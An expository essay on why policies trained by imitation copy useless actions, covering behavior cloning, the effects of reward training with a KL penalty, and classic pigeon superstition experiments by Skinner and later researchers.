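# Superstitious and vestigial behaviors in policies learned by imitation

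## What counts as a superstitious or vestigial action

An agent that learns by copying a demonstrator can pick up actions that contribute nothing to the result. Suppose a person records fifty demonstrations of opening a box, and each time taps the lid twice before lifting it, although the box would open just as reliably without the taps. A robot trained on those recordings will probably tap the lid twice before opening the box too. The tapping is *superstitious* if it never had an effect and persists only because it happened to accompany success. It is *vestigial* if it was once useful to the demonstrator, to an ancestor or at an earlier stage of training, but no longer is.

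### How the tap gets into the robot

The robot chooses its movements using a *policy*, a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. *Imitation learning* means training a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, and its simplest form is *behavior cloning*. As *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it, each demonstration supplies pairs of an observation and the action the expert took at that moment. The network learns to predict the action from the observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label, and nothing in this procedure checks whether the action helped.

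A *rollout* is one run of the policy in its environment. The policy's own actions determine what it observes next, so small errors can lead it into situations that the demonstrator never visited. This gap between the training data and the situations the policy encounters is called *distribution shift*. For example, a robot that taps slightly too hard may push the box to a spot that appears in none of the fifty recordings, where a habit that was harmless for the person has consequences for the robot.

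*Reward training*, or reinforcement learning, uses a score instead of a demonstrator. The agent tries actions, and training makes an action more likely when a higher score follows it. Useless actions can arise here too, because an action can come before a high score without causing it. The word "superstition" entered the study of learning through such a case, when Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, applied it to birds that behaved as if their movements produced food that actually arrived on a fixed schedule.

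A recording of the box-opening shows what the person did but not why. *CIVIL* (2025), a proposal for teaching robots by demonstration, tries to address this by having the teacher point out what mattered. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe that current robot policies map observations to actions without explicitly inferring the task. They grade imitation by how far the robot's scene departs from the demonstrator's. With the same objects in the same places, a good imitation is a similar motion. If the person filled a cup from a teapot and the robot has only a faucet, the robot can imitate only the purpose. A robot that taps the lid is an excellent imitator of the motion, but the tap wastes a second if the purpose is to open the box. Whether an action is useless therefore depends on a stated goal. If the goal were to perform a ceremony exactly as shown, the tap would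 be part of the task.

### Testing an action by removing it

Fix the goal, then, as an open box. An action is *useless* if removing it, with everything else kept workable, leaves the chance of success unchanged. In symbols, for an action $a$,

$$\Delta(a) = P(\text{success} \mid a \text{ kept}) - P(\text{success} \mid a \text{ removed, the rest kept workable}).$$

A useless action has $\Delta(a) = 0$. A positive value means that the action helps, and a negative value means that it does harm.

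The clause about keeping the rest workable is needed because unnecessary actions can depend on one another. Suppose the demonstrator picks up a pen, taps the lid of the box with it and puts it down. If only the first action is deleted, the robot tries to tap with a pen it isn't holding. The run fails, so picking up the pen looks essential, even though the box can be opened without it. Researchers in automated planning, the field that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, met this problem decades ago. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes one of their solutions, "greedy justification", which deletes an action together with every later action that depends on it, then checks whether the remaining plan is valid. In this example, it would remove all three pen actions, and the box would still open.

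Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) give the general form of the test in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*. A *reduction* of a plan consists of some or all of its actions, in the original order, that still reach the goal. A plan has no redundant actions if it has no shorter reduction. One can search for reductions by going through the plan and either applying or skipping each action, but the number of combinations doubles with every step. Deciding whether a plan is free of redundant actions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every long plan.

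Planning problems of this kind assume that each action has a known effect, so a plan either works or does not. Policies act on partial knowledge, so hindsight can make a sensible action look unnecessary. For example, a robot looking for a key opens three drawers and finds it in the third. It would have succeeded sooner without opening the first two, but opening them was reasonable because it did not know where the key was. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent's action as redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and satisfies no precondition of a later step, judged only by what the agent could have known beforehand. Under this definition, opening an unsearched drawer is not redundant, but going back to a drawer already found empty is, as is retrying a locked door without having fetched the key. A repeated action is not necessarily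 redundant, because some tasks need the same command several times in a row. The probabilities in $\Delta(a)$ should likewise range over all the situations the agent could not tell apart, including those in which the key was in the first drawer.

### No effect on success, but still a cost

A useless action can take time, use energy or cause wear. In planning theory, as in the work of Del Toro and colleagues, every action has a cost, but a plan's validity doesn't depend on its cost. In practice, a useless action can still make a plan fail if the time it takes causes the plan to miss a deadline.

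Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained simulated robots to place a square nut on a rod, using demonstrations from a pair of experienced teleoperators and a pair of inexperienced ones. Teleoperators steer a robot remotely to record its training data. With 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair, policies succeeded in 35% of runs within 25 seconds and in 52% within 100 seconds. For policies trained on the experienced pair, the rates were 55% and 57%. Most of the gap at 25 seconds therefore came from runs that succeeded later. Slow movement and fumbled grasps caused some of the delay, as did idle time, so these figures do not isolate useless actions. They do show that a delay that makes no difference under a 100-second limit can cause failure under a 25-second one.

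The same wait can also be harmless for a demonstrator but make a policy that copies it fail. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, recorded demonstrations with a low-cost robot arm in which the operator sat still for a median of 2.8 seconds before starting. After training on these recordings, a Diffusion Policy, which produces movements by refining random noise step by step, never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. Trained on the same demonstrations with the idle opening cut off, it failed to start in 15 of 150. Two other types of policy learned from the uncut recordings and started every time. The wait was useless to the operator but harmful in the Diffusion Policy clone, where $\Delta$ was well below zero.

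### Superstitious, vestigial or quietly useful

Removing an action shows whether it does anything now. Before classifying an action as superstitious or vestigial, researchers need to rule out a function nobody has noticed. Choosing between the two labels then requires knowing the action's history.

The tap on the lid, as described so far, is superstitious. It would be vestigial if the demonstrator had learned it on an older box whose latch used to stick. If a colleague across the bench hears the tap and steadies the box, the tap is a useful signal, though an experimenter who tests the robot alone will see no effect.

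An operator's pause is harder to classify. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that successful demonstrations often contain brief pauses just before a difficult maneuver such as a grasp or an insertion, and that policies trained on them also pause, sometimes indefinitely. The operator presumably uses the pause to judge the alignment. A policy that computes its next movement in a fixed fraction of a second does not need this time, which would make the copied pause vestigial. But Chen and colleagues also warn that filtering pauses and small actions out of the data can make the policy less precise, so some apparent pauses may be fine adjustments. The idle opening in Cowling's recordings is a simpler case, since no delicate movement followed it. It seems to have been in the data only because the recording began before the operator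 moved, which would make copying it superstitious.

A driver's mirror check changes nothing on most trips. If it prevents a collision on one trip in a thousand, someone who removed it from 100 test drives would have about a 90% chance of seeing no difference, and might conclude that it was useless. The check is a useful action with a small $\Delta$ and a large stake. Whether an action is vestigial also depends on the body performing it. A person turns their head to see the mirror, but a car with fixed cameras already has the rear view. If the car copied the head turn with a swiveling part, that movement would be vestigial.

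Players of real-time strategy games often click the same command many times a second. The usual explanation is that this keeps their fingers warm and their rhythm ready for moments that demand speed. Software doesn't need to warm up, so spam clicks in a cloned policy are vestigial. Some players, however, surely click out of habit and never gained anything by it, and a policy that copied those clicks copied a superstition, though both kinds of click look the same in a game record.

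Part of an action can sometimes be both superstitious and vestigial. One of Skinner's human examples is a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball. The twist takes its form from movements that steered the ball while it was still in the hand, but it no longer has any effect on the ball. Biologists have similar trouble classifying organs. They usually establish that a structure is vestigial by comparing related species, and some structures they once called vestigial turned out to have a function. When an action's history is unknown, the evidence often supports only calling it "useless", which is a weaker claim than calling it "superstitious" or "vestigial".

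### Irrelevant inputs and irrelevant outputs

People often conflate useless actions with *causal confusion*, a different fault in which a policy relies on an input that correlates with the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can then predict the driver's braking from the light instead of from the pedestrian in the road.

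Causal confusion can produce useless actions by making a policy respond to an irrelevant input. Once the cloned car brakes for any reason, the brake indicator light comes on, and the policy keeps braking because the light is on. The car may hold the brake on an empty road long after the pedestrian has gone.

Each fault also occurs without the other. The robot that taps the lid responds to the right input, since a closed box is what prompted the demonstrator to tap, but the tap is useless. Suppose instead that the demonstrations contain no tapping but were all recorded with a desk lamp on, and that the policy opens the box only when it detects lamplight. This policy makes no wasted movement, but it leaves the box shut when the lamp is off.

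One can test for an irrelevant input by changing it by hand and checking whether the policy's action changes, and for an irrelevant action by removing it and checking whether the policy still succeeds. De Haan and colleagues point out that switching the brake light on or off would change the confused policy's braking but not the expert's. The two faults also need different repairs. Masking the dashboard fixes the driving policy, but a robot that can see the box it has to open will keep tapping whatever else is masked, so the taps have to be dealt with in the training data. *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* (2022) does this by training agents to identify stretches of a demonstration that are irrelevant to the task. *CIVIL* addresses irrelevant inputs, using markers and spoken hints to direct the policy toward the features of the scene that drove the teacher's choices.

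### Why "how often?" has no single answer

Every demonstration in Cowling's recordings began with an idle period, and these periods made up 17.4% of all frames. The rate of useless waiting in this dataset is therefore about a sixth when counted by frames and 100% when counted by demonstrations. A count by tasks would also give 100%, but that figure would be of little use because the study covered only one task.

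The results also vary by task. Guo and colleagues counted a pause whenever the robot's hand stayed below 2 centimeters per second for at least half a second. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators paused for 22% of the time in the nut task and 8% of the time when moving a can between bins. A lower speed threshold or a longer minimum duration would have reduced both numbers. The same policies regrasped the object in 27% of nut runs and 7% of can runs. These are shares of runs rather than time, so comparing them with the pause figures doesn't show which behavior was more common. Some regrasps are also necessary, such as picking up a dropped nut.

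The reported rate also depends on how the average weighs long runs. Guo and colleagues computed the paused fraction of each run and then averaged over runs, so a short run counted as much as a long one. Ding and colleagues instead divided redundant actions by all actions executed, in failed and successful tasks together. By this measure, about 34% of actions were redundant for an agent that did simulated household chores and kept its memory as a written summary. An agent caught in a loop takes many more actions than one that finishes quickly, so a few such runs can dominate the rate. The 34% could mean that about a third of the actions in every run were redundant, or that most runs had few redundant actions and the rest got stuck in loops.

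## Why copying preserves actions that do nothing

A policy that imitates perfectly performs a useless action exactly as often as its demonstrator did. This follows from the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small. For $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $s_i$ and a demonstrated action $a_i$, the behavior-cloning loss of a policy $\pi$ is

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

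The negative log-likelihood loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's actions. It is zero if the policy gives every demonstrated action a probability of 1, and large if it gives those actions low probabilities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes it as the standard loss for policies that output probabilities.

### The clone matches the demonstrator's frequencies

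Suppose the demonstrator, facing a closed box, taps the lid before lifting it in 80% of runs and lifts it at once in the other 20%. A policy that taps with probability $p$ has a loss of $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$. This is lowest when $0.8/p = 0.2/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.8$. With natural logarithms, the loss at that point is 0.50, compared with 0.93 for a policy that taps in 99% of runs and 3.69 for one that taps in 1%. All three policies open the box equally often, and the one that taps least wastes the least time. It still has by far the highest loss, because the loss depends on how closely a policy matches the demonstrator's actions and not on whether the box opens.

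Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, derive the same loss by measuring how far the robot's policy is from the policy the teacher meant to show. They point out that the recordings contain what the teacher actually did, including mistakes, so training on them teaches the mistakes. Their method lets the robot assume that the teacher meant an action close to the recorded one, and it favors a simple, consistent explanation of the whole dataset. This should correct small errors from a shaky hand. But it may not remove a tap that comes at the same point in most demonstrations, because the tap is already simple and consistent, and the teacher may well have meant it.

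*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that a clone trained with this loss approaches the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs as the number of demonstrations grows, if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. This holds even if the demonstrator acts partly at random or performs badly. The paper's aim was to bound how much reward the clone loses. A policy that skipped the tap would lose none, but cloning keeps the reward by matching the entire run, including the taps.

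A learner may be unable to tell which part of the behavior is the mistake. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an imperfect demonstrator as one who follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise acts from some source of noise. Recovering the good policy's reward from fixed recordings is hard even if the learner knows the form of the noise. At 20% noise, each extra step in the task multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 1.25. Asking the demonstrator what to do in situations the learner reaches takes far less data. But if the noise is unknown and the good policy always acts the same way, the paper's guarantee requires $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest share of the noise that can fall on one action. A habit that always takes the same form has $\rho = 1$, so the guarantee no longer holds once the habit appears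 in half of all runs. If the tap appears in 80% of runs, it looks like part of the good policy, and leaving it out looks like noise.

### Adding a reward

Reward training ought to help, since it scores results. Developers often begin it from an imitated policy $\pi_0$ and subtract a penalty for departing from that policy, which protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as grammatical writing. Let $V(a)$ be the value of action $a$, meaning the reward expected after taking it, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

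$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)V(a) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best policy. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative for each action to zero:

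$$V(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is older than its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

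Now write the formula for tapping and for not tapping, and divide one by the other. $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{tap})}{\pi^*(\text{no tap})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{tap})}{\pi_0(\text{no tap})}\; e^{-c/\beta},$$

where $c$ is the amount of value the tap costs. If the tap costs nothing, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the robot still taps in exactly 80% of runs, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the general rule that equally rewarded behaviors keep their original ratio. In their simulation, one of two equally rewarded answers started out 15 times as probable as the other and was still 15 times as probable after training.

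A tap usually costs some time, and many reward schemes shrink a reward slightly for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a reward of 1 for opening the box, one wasted step lowers the value from 1 to 0.99, so $c = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$, which takes them from 4 to 3.62 and leaves the tap in 78% of runs. A cost of 0.3, equivalent to about 35 wasted steps, multiplies the odds by $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ and leaves the tap in 17%. The same calculation for other penalty strengths gives these rates of tapping:

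| Cost of the tap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 78.4% | 59.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 16.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used strength. At that strength, a single wasted step is enough to nearly eliminate the tap, as long as the reward depends on the delay. If the reward depends only on success, the top row applies. Developers who want shorter reasoning text therefore have to include its length in the reward.

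Small losses of reward can also add up over several rounds of training. Some developers periodically replace $\pi_0$ with the latest policy, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds ideally have the same result as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the tap lowers reward by 0.01, its frequency would fall from 80% to about 60% after ten rounds and to under 3% after fifty. If the tap had no effect on reward, its frequency would stay at 80%.

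The starting frequency also matters. If the imitated policy taps in 99.9% of runs, the 0.3 reduction in reward that cut an 80% habit to 17% leaves this one at 98%. If the imitated policy never omits the tap, no finite reduction removes it, because the formula multiplies the probability of omitting it, which is zero. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes how, in practice, the penalty for departing from a cloned policy grows without limit as that policy becomes nearly certain of its actions, which can make training unstable. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every action with some probability under $\pi_0$ keeps some probability at the optimum, so a tap that reduces reward can become rare but never disappears.

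### Drift without the penalty

Suppose there is no penalty, and the reward is 1 if the box opens and 0 if it doesn't. Every policy that always opens the box then gets the maximum score, however often it taps. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out that a vanishingly weak penalty would select the original policy restricted to its successful runs, which still taps 80% of the time. With no penalty at all, the objective doesn't favor this policy over others that always open the box, so the outcome depends on incidental details of training.

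Training draws a batch of runs, then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. If the tap has no effect on success, tapping runs have the same chance of being above average as the others, so the expected change in the tap's probability is zero. But a single batch can be uneven enough to change it. Suppose a half-trained robot opens the box half the time, and it tapped in eight of a batch of ten runs. Both runs without a tap will fail one time in four. If that happens and any of the tapping runs succeed, the update makes tapping more likely by coincidence, much as in Skinner's account of the pigeons. If both runs without a tap had succeeded, the update would usually have made tapping less likely. In either case, the next batch comes from the changed policy, and nothing in training returns the rate to 80%.

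Population geneticists call this kind of random change drift, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use one of their equations to describe language model training. The random part of each step shrinks with the square root of the batch size. They simulated a policy choosing among twelve answers, eight of them correct, under GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others in its group. One answer came to dominate after a median of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but with batches of 64 this had not happened when the simulation ended at 5,000 steps.

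Since the expected change is zero, the average tapping rate over many separate training runs should stay near 80%, even as individual runs drift away from it. If every run continues until the robot either always taps or never does, about 80% of the runs must end with it always tapping. This holds only approximately. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) splits the average change into a part proportional to the difference in reward, which is zero for a neutral action, and a much smaller part that comes from noise and grows with the square of the learning rate.

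A common habit can also grow without any luck. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy that chooses among whole outcomes at once. Let the outcomes be opening the box with a tap, opening it without one and failing to open it, and let $f$ be the probability of failure. For rewards of 1 and 0, their equation becomes

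$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{tap}}}{p_{\text{no tap}}} = f\,(p_{\text{tap}} - p_{\text{no tap}}).$$

As long as the robot sometimes fails, training widens the gap between the more common way of succeeding and the rarer one, because it reinforces the common one more often. The effect weakens as failures become rare. It would vanish if the robot first decided whether to tap and then chose separately how to lift the lid, since tapping and not tapping would be equally good options.

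Details of the training algorithm also matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied language models whose rewards came from a coin flip. On average, these rewards didn't push the probability of any answer up or down, but the models still became more deterministic because of clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can move a probability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that training with random rewards raised one math model's benchmark score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Proposed explanations are that clipping strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, that the model had already seen the test problems, or that stronger models gain from random rewards for some other reason. The review considers the question open.

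### Where the argument fails

A real clone can only approximate the demonstrator's habits because it learns from a limited number of demonstrations. If the demonstrator shows a habit in 80% of runs, an estimate of that rate from fifty demonstrations has a standard error of about six percentage points. A habit shown in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of never appearing in those fifty.

A policy may also be unable to represent what the demonstrator did. The person from the earlier example always taps twice and then lifts the lid. If the closed box looks the same before and after each tap, a policy without memory is trained on a single observation, followed by a tap two-thirds of the time and a lift one-third of the time. Its best option is to tap with probability 2/3 each time. This averages two taps per run, as in the demonstrations, but the robot skips the taps in a third of runs and taps five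 or more times in 13%. Feeding the policy its own past actions would let it count the taps, though de Haan and colleagues found that such inputs can cause causal confusion.

How the policy turns probabilities into movements matters even more. Many policies always take the most likely action instead of sampling, which turns an 80% habit into a 100% habit and eliminates a 40% one. The memoryless robot therefore taps forever and never opens the box, because tapping is always more likely than lifting. A long pause carries the same risk. If the demonstrator waits for fifty frames in front of an unchanging scene and then moves, waiting is the most likely action in each frame. Some policies output a single movement without probabilities, and *Physical AI* notes that these train on regression losses. Minimizing squared error makes a policy output the average of the demonstrated movements. If the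 demonstrator presses the lid with 10 newtons in 80% of runs and doesn't touch it in the rest, the clone presses with 8 newtons every time, a force nobody demonstrated.

A policy cloned from several demonstrators copies a blend of their habits, in proportions that depend on how training samples the data. In the nut-placing experiments of Guo and colleagues, one dataset had equal numbers of demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced operators, but 66% of the training sequences came from the inexperienced ones because their recordings were longer. Sampling this way gives slow habits extra weight. A blend can also perform worse than its parts. The mixed datasets needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate results predicted, and sampling every demonstration equally did not remove the excess. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the mixed policies succeeded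 in 47% of runs, five percentage points below policies trained only on the two inexperienced operators. A policy that can't distinguish between demonstrators might begin a movement in one person's style and finish it in another's, but the experiments do not establish that this was the cause.

Some training methods label each demonstration by quality and then ask the policy for high-quality behavior. If the label records only success and tapping is unrelated to success, 80% of the successful runs still include the tap. That share falls if the label rewards speed, and it can rise if better demonstrators tap more often. Suppose half the data comes from experts, who always tap and succeed in 90% of runs, and half from novices, who tap in 60% and succeed in 50%. The overall rate of tapping is 80%, but it is 86% among successful runs because most of those come from experts, so selecting for quality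 strengthens the superstition. Conditioning on a goal works the same way. A policy told to open the box copies the habits of people who were opening boxes, so it drops a tap that people make only in other tasks.

### Predictions that data can test

- A clone that samples its actions should perform each useless action about as often as its demonstrators did, and the match should improve with more demonstrations. Clones that consistently waste less than their demonstrators would count against the argument, or at least show that something besides the loss is filtering the data.
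- A clone that always takes its most likely action should turn majority habits into constant ones and lose minority habits. It should also get stuck more often where the demonstrator repeated an action or waited.
- Reward training with a penalty should leave costless habits at their old rates. For costly ones, the log-odds should fall by $c/\beta$, so a graph of the change against the cost should be a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. Habits that appear in nearly every demonstration should outlast others of the same cost.
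- Without a penalty, repeated training runs from the same clone should end with different rates of a neutral action, and they should spread apart faster with smaller batches. If the average over runs also moves toward the more common option, that points to the feedback described by Sinha and colleagues, or to clipping.
- Keeping only successful demonstrations should not change how often a useless action occurs, unless the people who perform it are also the more skilled ones. Comparing runs by the same person, with and without the action, can tell these cases apart.

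## Unearned rewards and outdated traits in animals

The oldest evidence of useless actions comes from animals that had no demonstrator to copy. Psychologists looked for superstition by feeding pigeons on a timer, so nothing a bird did could affect when the food arrived. Biologists looked for vestigial behavior in populations that had lost the predator, parasite or mate that once made the behavior useful.

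### Food on a timer

Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of eight birds developed rituals distinct enough that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between meals. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and the sixth made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been prominent before the timed feeding began.

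Skinner explained the rituals with a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when food appears, which makes it a little more likely to do the same thing again. The next delivery is then more likely to come while the bird is doing it, which strengthens the habit further. Repetitions that bring no food weaken the habit, so the loop works best when deliveries are close together. An interval of fifteen seconds was very effective and a minute much less so, although after one bird had developed its ritual, Skinner could lengthen the interval to two minutes without any sign of weakening.

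Another bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp turn of the head to the left. Over many hours this grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the timed feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Most of its hops had gone unfed even during timed feeding, which presumably made the absence of food harder to notice. The hop returned when timed feeding resumed. After Skinner extinguished it a second time, the same feeding produced a different ritual, walking about the cage. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (2022), a review, explains that the variety of rituals mattered to Skinner's case because rituals that differ from bird to bird look arbitrary and not like the normal behavior of the species.

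Skinner published too little data to test that explanation. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner omitted the number of sessions, how close each ritual came to the food and how its rate changed. The feedback loop requires the ritual to sometimes occur just before food, which readers cannot check. Skinner also conceded that the pairings were not entirely accidental. Pigeons behave much alike just after the hopper disappears, so feeding them at fixed intervals tends to reward whatever pigeons usually do at that point.

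### The seconds before food

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure while an observer pressed buttons to record each bird's activities, producing a profile of its behavior for every second between meals. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds on another. Each bird spent between 72 and 137 daily sessions on the two schedules.

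The birds settled into fixed sequences. Soon after eating they turned, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, and these *interim activities* differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval each bird began a *terminal response*, which it usually continued until the food arrived. On the 12-second schedule, all four ended up pecking at the wall around the hopper. Some of Skinner's rituals may have been interim activities, which rarely occurred close to food and so were unlikely to be rewarded by accident.

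The way pecking took over is even harder to explain with the feedback loop. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, and no other act coincided with food as often. On Skinner's account, this behavior should have grown stronger, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had never pecked in an earlier session. Once a bird started pecking, it never changed to another terminal response, over anywhere from 45 to 140 sessions.

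Pecking also varied with the probability of food. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get no food for another eight. Two birds pecked slightly less during part of that gap. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that because food makes pigeons peck, a moment that reliably precedes food comes to trigger pecking too, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They did not think this explained every case. One bird kept its head in the hopper as its terminal response throughout its first schedule, and the idea does not explain why the others pecked at a wall.

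A record this detailed can show that an action's closeness in time to food does not determine whether it becomes dominant. But because the experimenters did not control what a bird was doing when its food came, the record cannot rule out an effect of accidental pairings.

### Changing the odds of an accident

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reported nine experiments, some of which deliberately changed those odds. Most of the birds were older White Carneaux females, and most received food every 15 seconds. The first four behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then came back and moved along its wall, stepping from side to side, bumping it with the breast, scratching at it, swinging the neck and bobbing the head. One bird often stood nearly still beside the wall instead. Movement along the wall appeared within the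 first two sessions. Skinner had described almost all of its components, but as different rituals performed by different birds.

If accident chooses the ritual, the same accident would have had to befall nearly every bird. Four further experiments, each with four pigeons, tested the idea more directly:

| Change to the procedure | Expected if accidental reward sets the ritual | Result |
|---|---|---|
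| Train two birds to peck the wall and two to turn before timed feeding begins | The trained action persists, because food often catches the bird doing it | Both actions declined quickly and movement along the wall took over |
| Stop food for 12 sessions, then resume it | New rituals appear | Movement along the wall returned |
| Give food as soon as the bird has stayed by the wall for 3 seconds | Birds spend much more of their time there | No consistent increase |
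| Withhold food if the bird is near the wall | Birds avoid the wall | All four first developed movement along the wall; one kept it, and three shifted toward standing away or circling |

The first test bears most directly on Skinner's loop, because it gave two actions a bigger head start than any accident could. The observer did not know which bird had learned which action. In the last test, withholding food reduced the behavior in three birds, which shows that consequences matter. But those birds turned to movements that other pigeons had already shown under timed feeding, rather than inventing new ones.

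Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding triggers parts of the pigeon's normal food-getting behavior. To test this, they moved the hopper from the wall to a hole in the middle of the floor. Two of four birds then walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching for scattered seed, while the other two still spent time moving along a wall. Circling away after a meal makes sense in a field, where seeds usually lie near other seeds. The movements along the wall are harder to explain. They resemble young pigeons' begging, but Timberlake and Lucas left open whether begging accounts for all of them.

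Their birds also pecked much less than Staddon and Simmelhag's. In an experiment that ran for 50 sessions, two of four birds eventually pecked in about 20% of observations, and the other two hardly pecked. Breed and length of training probably explain part of the difference. The low rate of pecking counts against the idea that timed feeding simply shifts the way birds peck at food to the moment before food arrives, but not against the broader claim, shared by both pairs of researchers, that timed feeding selects from behavior the bird already has.

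Accidental reward may still help to keep an action going. Several experimenters have found that pigeons that earn food with as few as three pecks at a lighted key keep pecking it even when the food no longer depends on pecking. Timberlake and Lucas argue that pecking a bright target is natural food-getting behavior, which regular feeding keeps triggering. Their own birds had learned to peck a wall but later stopped. Accidental reward is therefore a poor explanation of which rituals appear. It may explain why some of them last, but this is unproven.

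On this reading, the circling that became a standard example of superstition is closer to a vestigial action, because it helps the animal find seeds outdoors but not in a cage.

### Can a pigeon tell what it caused?

A pigeon might act as if it controlled the food because it cannot tell that the food comes whatever it does, which would be a failure of *discrimination*. Or it might be able to tell and still tend to act, which would be a *bias*. Killeen (1978) devised an experiment to separate the two, and *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) repeated and extended it.

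In Killeen's procedure, a pigeon pecked at a lighted key in the center of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the light off, and sometimes the apparatus turned it off independently of the bird. Two side keys then lit up, in effect meaning "I did it" and "I didn't do it", and the bird earned food by choosing the correct one. The pigeons chose correctly on 80–90% of trials. They favored an answer when it earned more food, and they chose "I did it" more often when the light went off soon after a peck. Killeen concluded that superstition is a matter of bias.

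Gomes-Ng and colleagues computed a separate score for each. Let $C_1$ and $E_1$ be a bird's correct choices and errors after events it caused, and $C_0$ and $E_0$ the same counts after events it did not cause. Discrimination is

$$\log d = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{C_1}{E_1}\cdot\frac{C_0}{E_0}\right),$$

and bias toward "I did it" is

$$\log b = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{C_1}{E_1}\cdot\frac{E_0}{C_0}\right).$$

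Suppose a bird chooses "I did it" after 95 of 100 events it caused and after 60 of 100 events it did not cause. With logarithms to base 10, its discrimination score is 0.55 and its bias score is 0.73. The bird can tell the two kinds of event apart, but it chooses "I did it" far too often after events it did not cause. A bird that guesses at random scores zero on both.

The replication used six pigeons and three kinds of event: the light going off, three seconds of food and three seconds of darkness. The birds discriminated best when the light went off, less well after darkness and close to chance after food. Extra training on trials that offered only the correct key raised accuracy somewhat, but the increase was not statistically significant. All six birds preferred the right-hand key, which meant "I did it" for three of them and "I didn't do it" for the other three, so they had no general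 bias toward "I did it".

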